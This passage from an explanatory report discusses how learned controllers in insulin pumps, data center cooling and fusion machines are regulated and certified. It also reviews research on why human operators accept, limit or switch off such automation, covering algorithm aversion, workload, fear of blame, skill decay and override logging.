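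### A phone app that drained the pump's battery

Reviewing the dosing algorithm doesn't protect users from faults elsewhere in the system. In 2024, Tandem recalled version 2.7 of the iPhone app that worked with its t:slim X2 pump and Control-IQ. The app could repeatedly crash and restart, communicating with the pump after each restart. This could drain the pump's battery, causing it to shut down earlier than the wearer expected and stop delivering insulin.

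The FDA gave this recall its most serious classification. By mid-April 2024, Tandem had received 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths. The reports came from users or people acting for them, so they don't give a reliable injury rate, and some injuries may have had other causes. Tandem fixed the problem with a new version of the app.

The failure came from the connection between two devices, not from Control-IQ's calculations, and it showed up after the app had reached a large number of phones. To prepare for such problems, the FDA's regulation requires makers whose devices work together to agree on who handles complaints, investigations and injury reports. The agency can also require a company to collect data after clearance to look for rare harms, because a three-month trial with a few hundred people would be unlikely to reveal a fault that affects one user in several thousand.

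### Who approves a cooling controller

No authority in the US or the EU appears to certify the software that chooses the most efficient settings for a cooling plant. Standards cover the equipment the software controls. ASHRAE Standard 15, for example, sets safety requirements for refrigeration systems, including protection against excessive pressure. A chiller must meet the same requirements whether its setpoint comes from an engineer, a schedule or a neural network.

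IEC 60730, an international standard for automatic electrical controls, classifies software by how safety depends on it. Equipment safety does not depend on class A functions. Class B functions prevent unsafe operation, and class C functions prevent special hazards such as explosions. Software that picks a water temperature to save energy would normally be in class A. The cutout that stops the compressor when the pressure gets too high needs much stronger evidence.

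Uptime Institute's Tier certification assesses whether a data center can keep running during maintenance or equipment failures. It might establish that a backup chiller is available, but not that a learned controller will turn it on at the right time.

Contracts cover much of what regulations and standards don't. A data center's lease may promise tenants a certain temperature range and credits if the air gets too warm. A contract with a software vendor can specify which settings the software may change, who can disable it and who pays for damage. The constraints that DeepMind, Trane and the facility managers wrote for BCOOLER served some of the same purposes. Such terms can be stricter than a regulation and fit the building better, but they depend on what the owner thinks to ask for. They're also usually private, so other owners can't learn much from them.

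### Is an energy optimizer a "safety component" in Europe?

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure, such as critical digital infrastructure and the supply of heating or electricity. They also include AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, when the product needs an independent assessment.

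A large data center can count as critical digital infrastructure, so whether its cooling software is high-risk under the AI Act depends on the meaning of "safety component". The Act's preamble gives fire alarm control in cloud computing centers as an example. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the term. Under its preamble, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimization or automation don't qualify.

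An energy optimizer could still fall under the high-risk rules, because the amended definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu also includes a component whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. In *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), the law firm Cooley similarly says that products with AI that only optimizes performance avoid the high-risk rules if a failure wouldn't create health or safety risks.

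The answer may therefore depend on the rest of the plant. If the local control system checks every command and can return to the old rules, a failure of the optimizer should mostly waste energy. If a learned policy controls every fan in a server room and nothing else limits the temperature, it's easier to argue that its failure endangers property. Even then, the infrastructure rule refers to systems *intended* as safety components, so the provider could still say that this one was meant only to save energy. The likely position for several systems is:

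| System | Likely treatment | When the high-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| AI that controls fire alarms in a critical data center | High-risk | December 2, 2027 |
| Cooling optimizer with independent checks | Probably not high-risk | Never, unless its role changes |
| Learned safety function built into a chiller | Mainly under EU machinery rules | Depends on those rules |
| Learned insulin dosing | High-risk, as part of a medical device | August 2, 2028 |

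The EU postponed both dates largely because the technical standards companies need weren't ready, according to Cooley. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists the same new dates. As of December 2026, then, neither set of high-risk duties applies to these controllers.

The machinery rules are also unfinished. The 2026 amendments took most AI in machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) instead obliges the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation.

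EU law puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class for medical devices, so an insulin controller already needs an independent assessment. The AI Act would add requirements only if the controller counts as AI. Its preamble excludes systems that follow rules written entirely by people, which might leave out a PID controller like the 670G's. The neural network that the University of Virginia trained to copy another controller would almost certainly count.

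Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must keep logs, and the people overseeing it must be able to override or stop it. The Act also has its own version of the change plan, under which a change the provider described in the original assessment doesn't require a new assessment. None of these requirements apply to an energy optimizer outside the high-risk group, so its operator would have to get an off switch through the contract.

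### Fusion licenses are mostly about radiation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its proposed fusion rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines*, in February 2026. The proposed rule treats a fusion machine as a kind of particle accelerator rather than a nuclear reactor, and licenses the radioactive material it uses and produces.

The NRC reasons first that a fusion machine needs active control to keep its reaction going, so the reaction stops when control fails, whereas a fission reactor needs active control to stop the chain reaction and then cooling to remove the remaining heat. The NRC also expects that a credible accident with one of the designs now under development would give a person outside the site a dose of less than 1 rem, ten times the ordinary annual limit for a member of the public. If a design proved much more hazardous, the agency could add conditions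 to its license.

An applicant would have to describe the machine, its operating and emergency procedures, staff training, inspections, and how it keeps track of radioactive material. The description of radiation protection must include all interlocks, access controls, shielding, monitors and any other system used to control radiation or radioactive material. Plasma control software isn't named, but the review could cover it if the applicant depended on it to keep radioactive material contained.

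A learned policy could therefore disrupt the plasma repeatedly and damage an expensive machine without breaking radiation safety rules. Preventing that would be up to the company and perhaps its investors and insurers.

In draft guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the radiation safety officer should have independent authority to stop operations that seem unsafe. The officer would not have to persuade the plasma control team first. The guidance also calls for interlocks that reduce radiation and set off an alarm if someone enters a dangerous area by mistake.

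CATF (2026), an environmental group, doesn't expect the rule to be final until 2027, and Congress has set a deadline at the end of that year. Many states license radioactive material themselves and don't have to wait for it. World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026) reported the first state framework in June. By September 1, Tennessee had issued Type One Energy a license under that framework, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee issues licence for fusion plant* (2026).

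French law classes ITER as a major nuclear installation. The French government authorized its construction in 2012, after the nuclear regulator reviewed its safety. One reason for the stricter treatment is the amount of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The NRC expects ITER to hold up to 4,000 grams, or about 40 million curies, while US companies have told the agency to expect about 5 to 10 million curies in their machines.

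ITER divides its control systems into three groups. Conventional systems run the machine, interlocks protect the equipment, and separate safety systems protect people and the environment. Plasma control belongs to the first group. A learned policy for plasma control would have to satisfy ITER's own engineers, but the regulator would probably care more about whether the safety systems work even if the policy fails.

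### Certify the simple part and don't depend on the rest

Under both the cooling and fusion rules, engineers put a simple protective layer around a complicated controller, then collect strong evidence that the layer works. They don't have to prove that the controller always makes good decisions, because the layer is supposed to work even when the controller makes bad ones.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, makes this strategy precise. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system doing the right thing, such as closing a valve when the pressure is too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels. At level 2, a protective function that is rarely needed must fail fewer than one in 100 times when it is needed. At level 3, the limit is one in 1,000.

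An ordinary controller doesn't need safety certification if the protection system is sufficiently independent of it. But engineers then can't assume that the controller will have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however well it has performed. Separating the two suits learned controllers because nobody has to explain a neural network. Engineers can test a protective device such as a pressure switch far more thoroughly, because it has only one input and two states.

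Using AI inside the protective layer is harder. IEC 61508 recommends against AI for correcting faults at level 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more open to AI. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that is outside the function but can still affect it, and from AI that is isolated well enough to have no effect. ISO and IEC have been working on a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

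An energy optimizer can easily be in the middle group, because it may make the protective layer work more often. Suppose an interlock fails once in every 500 times it is needed. If the old controller needs it once every ten years, the plant can expect one unprotected failure in 5,000 years. A learned controller that saves energy by running close to the limits might need it once a year. The plant can then expect one every 500 years with the same interlock. An operator should therefore count how often the protection acts, even if it works every time.

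Engineers also have to test the handover to the fallback controller as carefully as the interlock, as the disruptions at HL-3 showed.

A controller can cause harm even if none of its commands breaks a rule. Suppose a pump may deliver up to 2 units of insulin an hour to someone who needs 1, and each extra unit eventually lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. A faulty sensor reads too high, so the controller delivers the maximum for three hours. Every dose is within the limit, but the wearer has received 3 extra units, enough to lower their glucose by 150 mg/dL. If they started at 180 mg/dL and ate nothing, they would be heading toward 30, which is dangerously low.

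Engineers could add a limit on the total dose over several hours. That would help here, but it could also withhold insulin from someone who was ill and needed more. They could instead use a model to predict whether each dose would lead to low glucose, as a predictive safety filter does for other machines. But the protective layer would then no longer be simple to certify, because engineers would have to show that its model of the wearer's body was right when the wearer was ill, exercising or asleep.

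## Why operators accept, limit or withdraw control

A law or contract can guarantee that someone can switch off a learned controller, but it doesn't determine when they will. Operators may limit or withdraw control for any of four reasons. They may misjudge the controller. Supervising it may take more effort than it saves them. They may expect to be blamed for a failure while someone else gets the savings. Or the evidence they have may justify their caution.

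It matters why someone limits or withdraws control, because better information might change their mind if they have misjudged the controller, but it won't help if the alarms wake them every night.

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject. Disuse means neglecting automation or using it too little, and misuse means relying on it too much. Abuse means that designers or managers automate a task without considering the people who will work with the result. Lee and See add the idea of calibration, which is how well an operator's trust matches what the automation can do. Of the four explanations, only misjudgment involves poor calibration. An operator who knows exactly how good a controller is could still turn it off for any of the other three reasons.

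### Losing confidence after a visible mistake

Misjudgment is the explanation with the most experimental support. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how people react to an imperfect algorithm. In one, 361 participants predicted how well business students had done, using data from their applications. The researchers randomly assigned them to see 15 of a statistical model's forecasts, make 15 of their own, do both or do neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

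The model was more accurate than the people in all five studies, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform a human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

A plant operator who wrongly distrusts a controller may have trouble correcting the error. Lee and See point out that people can watch an advisory system without following its advice, but they can't watch a controller run a pump unless they let it. An operator who turns the controller off therefore loses the evidence that might restore their trust. Two operators with slightly different first impressions could end up with very different levels of trust, because one leaves the controller on and sees it work while the other learns nothing more about it.

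How obvious a mistake is seems to matter too. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, a 2026 conference presentation by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on mistakes that even a person with little expertise would recognize. These put people off more than equally wrong mistakes that were harder to spot. Participants reacted in much the same way to a person who had made a blatant mistake, so the reaction may not be specific to algorithms. Giving participants more expertise weakened the reaction. BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint under a 45°F limit would have looked like a blatant mistake to anyone who didn't know which sensor the limit applied to.

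The Google plant that changed its settings during a tornado watch partly fits this explanation, because its operators were suspicious of a decision that turned out to be good, but they looked into it before judging it. None of the cases documents an operator removing a learned controller that later proved right.

The tokamak teams don't fit this pattern, because they tried again after the failures at HL-3 and EAST. They had built the policies, so they had more patience than most operators would, and they could make changes before the next attempt.

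### How much control people want to keep

Being able to change something makes a large difference in experiments. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, told 288 people that a model's predictions of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. That rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. A second study, with 816 participants, varied the size of the permitted change:

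| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People wanted some control over the model, but the amount hardly mattered. Those who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts overall because more of them used it.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested the idea again with 280 participants and also found that adjustment reduced aversion. They also tested a model that showed how it reached its predictions, but the effect was smaller than they expected and not statistically significant. This slightly weakens the case for using readable rules to win over building staff, although a study of this size could miss a modest benefit.

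Adjustment can also make results worse. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), participants who could see how a product forecast worked, but had no extra controls for changing the model, had the lowest errors. Adding those controls canceled the benefit, partly because dragging one value could change the forecast enormously. The two findings are compatible if the limits are tight enough, since a small adjustable range may persuade people to keep the algorithm without letting them make its results much worse.

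The 670G and iLet insulin pumps allow a rough comparison. The 670G had a fixed standard glucose target, and many people stopped using it. The iLet lets wearers move the target by only 10 mg/dL, and most people in its trial said they would recommend it. Sensors had also improved by then, so the adjustable target can't be the only reason for the difference.

A maker's promises can also affect acceptance. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 participants used algorithms more when the algorithms had a "learning" label. But some users of closed-loop insulin systems were disappointed because they had expected the algorithm to learn faster, so the label may only postpone aversion.

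All these experiments are a limited guide to how plant operators behave, because the participants were mostly students and online workers with a few dollars at stake. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the usual alternative to the algorithm was a guess, whereas a building engineer who turns off a learned controller goes back to a rule-based one that has run the building for years. Preferring the older controller to a new one isn't the same error as preferring one's own guess to a better model. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) notes that researchers also dispute whether people avoid algorithms by default.

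### More work than it saves

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic account of why supervision is hard. A company installs a computer because it controls the process better than a person can, then asks a person to check that the computer is working properly. That person can't follow every decision in real time and may not know what correct behavior looks like. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

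An operator who cares only about workload and results should leave the controller on if

work saved + value of better results > checking + interruptions + work to restore it after an exit.

The 670G is the strongest case for this explanation. For some of the people who stopped using it, the burden of its chores and alarms probably outweighed the benefit, even though the dosing worked.

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say that designers often overlook how rare the condition being detected is. Suppose a chiller fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but goes off wrongly in 1% of the other checks. In 100,000 checks, it will go off correctly 99 times and wrongly 999 times, so about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. A technician who starts ignoring this alarm is responding sensibly to its record, but will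 eventually miss a real fault.

The effort explanation also covers people who wanted more automation, since Google's operators asked for the system to have direct control because following its advice took work. It explains less well why data center operators in surveys refuse learned control. Donnellan and colleagues found that 51% of respondents saw higher staff productivity as a benefit of AI, but far fewer would let it control equipment. Some may have expected the productivity to come from other uses, such as writing procedures. Still, many seem to be turning down something they expect would save work.

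Some operators withdraw control from automation to give themselves more to do. Bainbridge's evidence is a single anecdote about a working automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She connects this to skill and status, because monitoring is boring but carries a lot of responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to maintain their skills.

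Operators in some paper mills also rejected automatic controllers, according to a 1988 field study by Zuboff that Lee and See cite. One operator said, "I used to listen to sounds the boiler makes," and felt uneasy without them. A learned controller that moves the work from the machine room to a screen could cause similar unease even if it made no bad decisions.

### Blame without a share of the savings

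A facility manager may have good reason to refuse a controller that would benefit the company. Suppose it saves $5,000 a year in one server room and causes an extra $100,000 outage once every 50 years. The company's average yearly gain is

$5,000 − $100,000/50 = $3,000.

The manager probably receives none of this money but could lose their job over the outage. If the outage came every ten years instead, the company would lose an average of $5,000 a year, so it should refuse the controller too. The risk of blame therefore best explains a refusal when the controller is good for the company as a whole.

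There is less direct research on this explanation. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, include rewards and penalties among the influences on whether people use automation, along with its reliability and the mental effort it takes. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew they were delegating to an automatic controller, while others believed they were delegating to another operator, although the same automatic controller ran the pump. Trust was more closely tied to the decision to delegate when participants knew it was a machine. They may have felt solely responsible for what the machine did, but would have shared responsibility with a colleague. This is an interpretation, since the experiment didn't involve real blame.

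NTT's German data center fits this explanation, because the client had asked for the cooling pilot and so was less likely to blame NTT if something went wrong. But NTT doesn't say this affected its decision.

Fear of blame doesn't easily explain why people stop using automatic dosing on the 670G insulin pump. Adults who wear the pump experience both its benefits and its harms, and have no employer to blame them, yet about a third of users in some clinics stopped automatic dosing. Fear of judgment can still affect people with diabetes. Some people who stopped using Loop, another automated insulin system, had worried that their doctor would disapprove.

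### Caution that fits the evidence

A short record without violations is limited evidence that a controller is safe. The learned policy in the Chinese data center ran for about 2,000 hours without a thermal violation. If violations happen independently at a steady rate, operators can conclude from n hours without one, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/n per hour. For 2,000 hours, that limit is one violation every 667 hours, or roughly one every four weeks. The true rate may be far lower, but operators can't establish that from the record alone.

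To rule out a rate of more than one violation every ten years, the operator would need 30 years without one. A company with 30 similar sites could collect that much evidence in a year, which may be one reason Meta could expand its controller across many buildings. A company with two server rooms can't, so it has to depend on other people's results. Donnellan and colleagues say the few organizations with experience of specialized AI are reluctant to share it because they fear giving away a competitive advantage.

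The Chinese operator's decisions fit this explanation well, because it gave the policy more control in stages as results came in. The tokamak teams that first let their controllers run for a tenth of a second, or at the end of a shot, were similarly careful.

Among the young people in Colorado, those who started the 670G with the highest HbA1c had the largest average improvement, but they were also the most likely to stop using it. If glucose were all that mattered, they would have had the most reason to continue. They may have given more weight to sleep and convenience, which is reasonable, but then the evidence about glucose doesn't explain their choice.

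There may be another mismatch among data center operators. If Donnellan and colleagues are right about why operators have become more cautious, some are judging cooling software by the mistakes of office chatbots. Lee and See would call this low functional specificity, which means trust that doesn't distinguish between parts of a system.

Another problem is that this explanation can excuse any refusal, since an operator can always ask for more evidence. It becomes testable if the operator writes down beforehand what result would justify wider control.

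### An override that nobody practices

Operators can also leave automation in charge for too long. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system failed, until it ran aground. They also describe pilots who trusted an Airbus A320's autopilot and didn't take over before it crashed the plane. Neither system was a learned controller, but both crews had the authority to intervene and didn't use it.

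Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Good control can also hide a developing fault. If a cooling tower slowly clogs, a controller can compensate by running the fans harder, and the water temperature will look normal until the fans reach full speed. An operator watching only the temperature would then have to take over a plant with no spare capacity.

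Skills also fade, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may adjust the process too much or too late and make it oscillate. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) notes that a fully automated task becomes an extra monitoring task, which people do badly.

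*Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (Weinschenk, 2026) applies these concerns to data centers, mostly using evidence from other fields because direct research is limited. In one aviation study, pilots who trusted AI more were slower to override it, even when aircraft were at risk of collision. In a medical study, doctors who had been using AI became worse over three months at finding abnormalities without it. Weinschenk doesn't give the size of either effect.

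The data center evidence consists of managers' reports. Some managers had seen staff focus so hard on scanning QR codes that they missed visible fuel and coolant leaks. Weinschenk also warns that new employees who learn the job with AI may never develop the skills their older colleagues are losing.

A general tendency to trust machines may not be the main reason people miss automation failures. Lee and See report an experiment in which, in one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 19%. Screening out trusting applicants would therefore be a doubtful remedy.

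Skill decay also makes reliance harder to interpret. The log would look the same whether staff leave a controller on because they have seen it work, as they may in its first year, or because nobody remembers how to run the plant without it, as may happen by its tenth.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them a simulator. Weinschenk recommends regular manual drills for all staff. Running a chiller plant on its old rules for one day a month would give up only about 3% of the savings and would confirm that the fallback works. It wouldn't give people much practice at diagnosing faults, so some drills should include a simulated fault. Such practice can't help a tokamak operator correct a policy within a millisecond, but it could help someone whose insulin pump has manual settings that are months out of date.

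### What an override log should record

Most of the case reports leave out the information that would separate these explanations. A useful log would include, for every exit from learned control:

1. whether a person, a rule or a lost connection ended it
2. the sensor readings and the action the controller had chosen
3. the person's reason, written down at the time
4. what the person or fallback did instead, and what happened over the next few hours
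5. who restored the controller, and when

The outcome of an operator's takeover is the hardest part to interpret. If the building stays cool, it might have stayed cool under the learned controller too. The software could keep recording what the controller would have done, and a simulator could estimate the result, but the estimate would be only as accurate as the simulator.

A log of overrides also leaves out the times when someone should have intervened and didn't. To find those, an engineer would have to review a random sample of the decisions nobody questioned.

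The written reasons may not be reliable either. "Sensor fault" is an easier thing to tell a manager than "I was afraid you'd blame me." A company with enough similar sites could test the explanations more directly by changing one thing at randomly chosen sites and seeing whether overrides fall:

| Change | Explanation that a fall in overrides would support |
|---|---|
| Show staff how the controller and the old rules compare each month | Misjudgment |
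| Remove repeated alarms and restore control automatically after brief data gaps | Too much effort |
| Promise not to discipline staff for failures within the agreed limits, and give the site a share of the savings | Blame |

To judge whether operators' caution was justified, we need a different test: whether their overrides prevented harm. If most did, a fall in overrides would be a bad result even if it saved energy.

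An insulin pump maker with thousands of users could run such a test much more easily than a company with two chiller plants, if its pumps recorded who or what ended automatic dosing each time.
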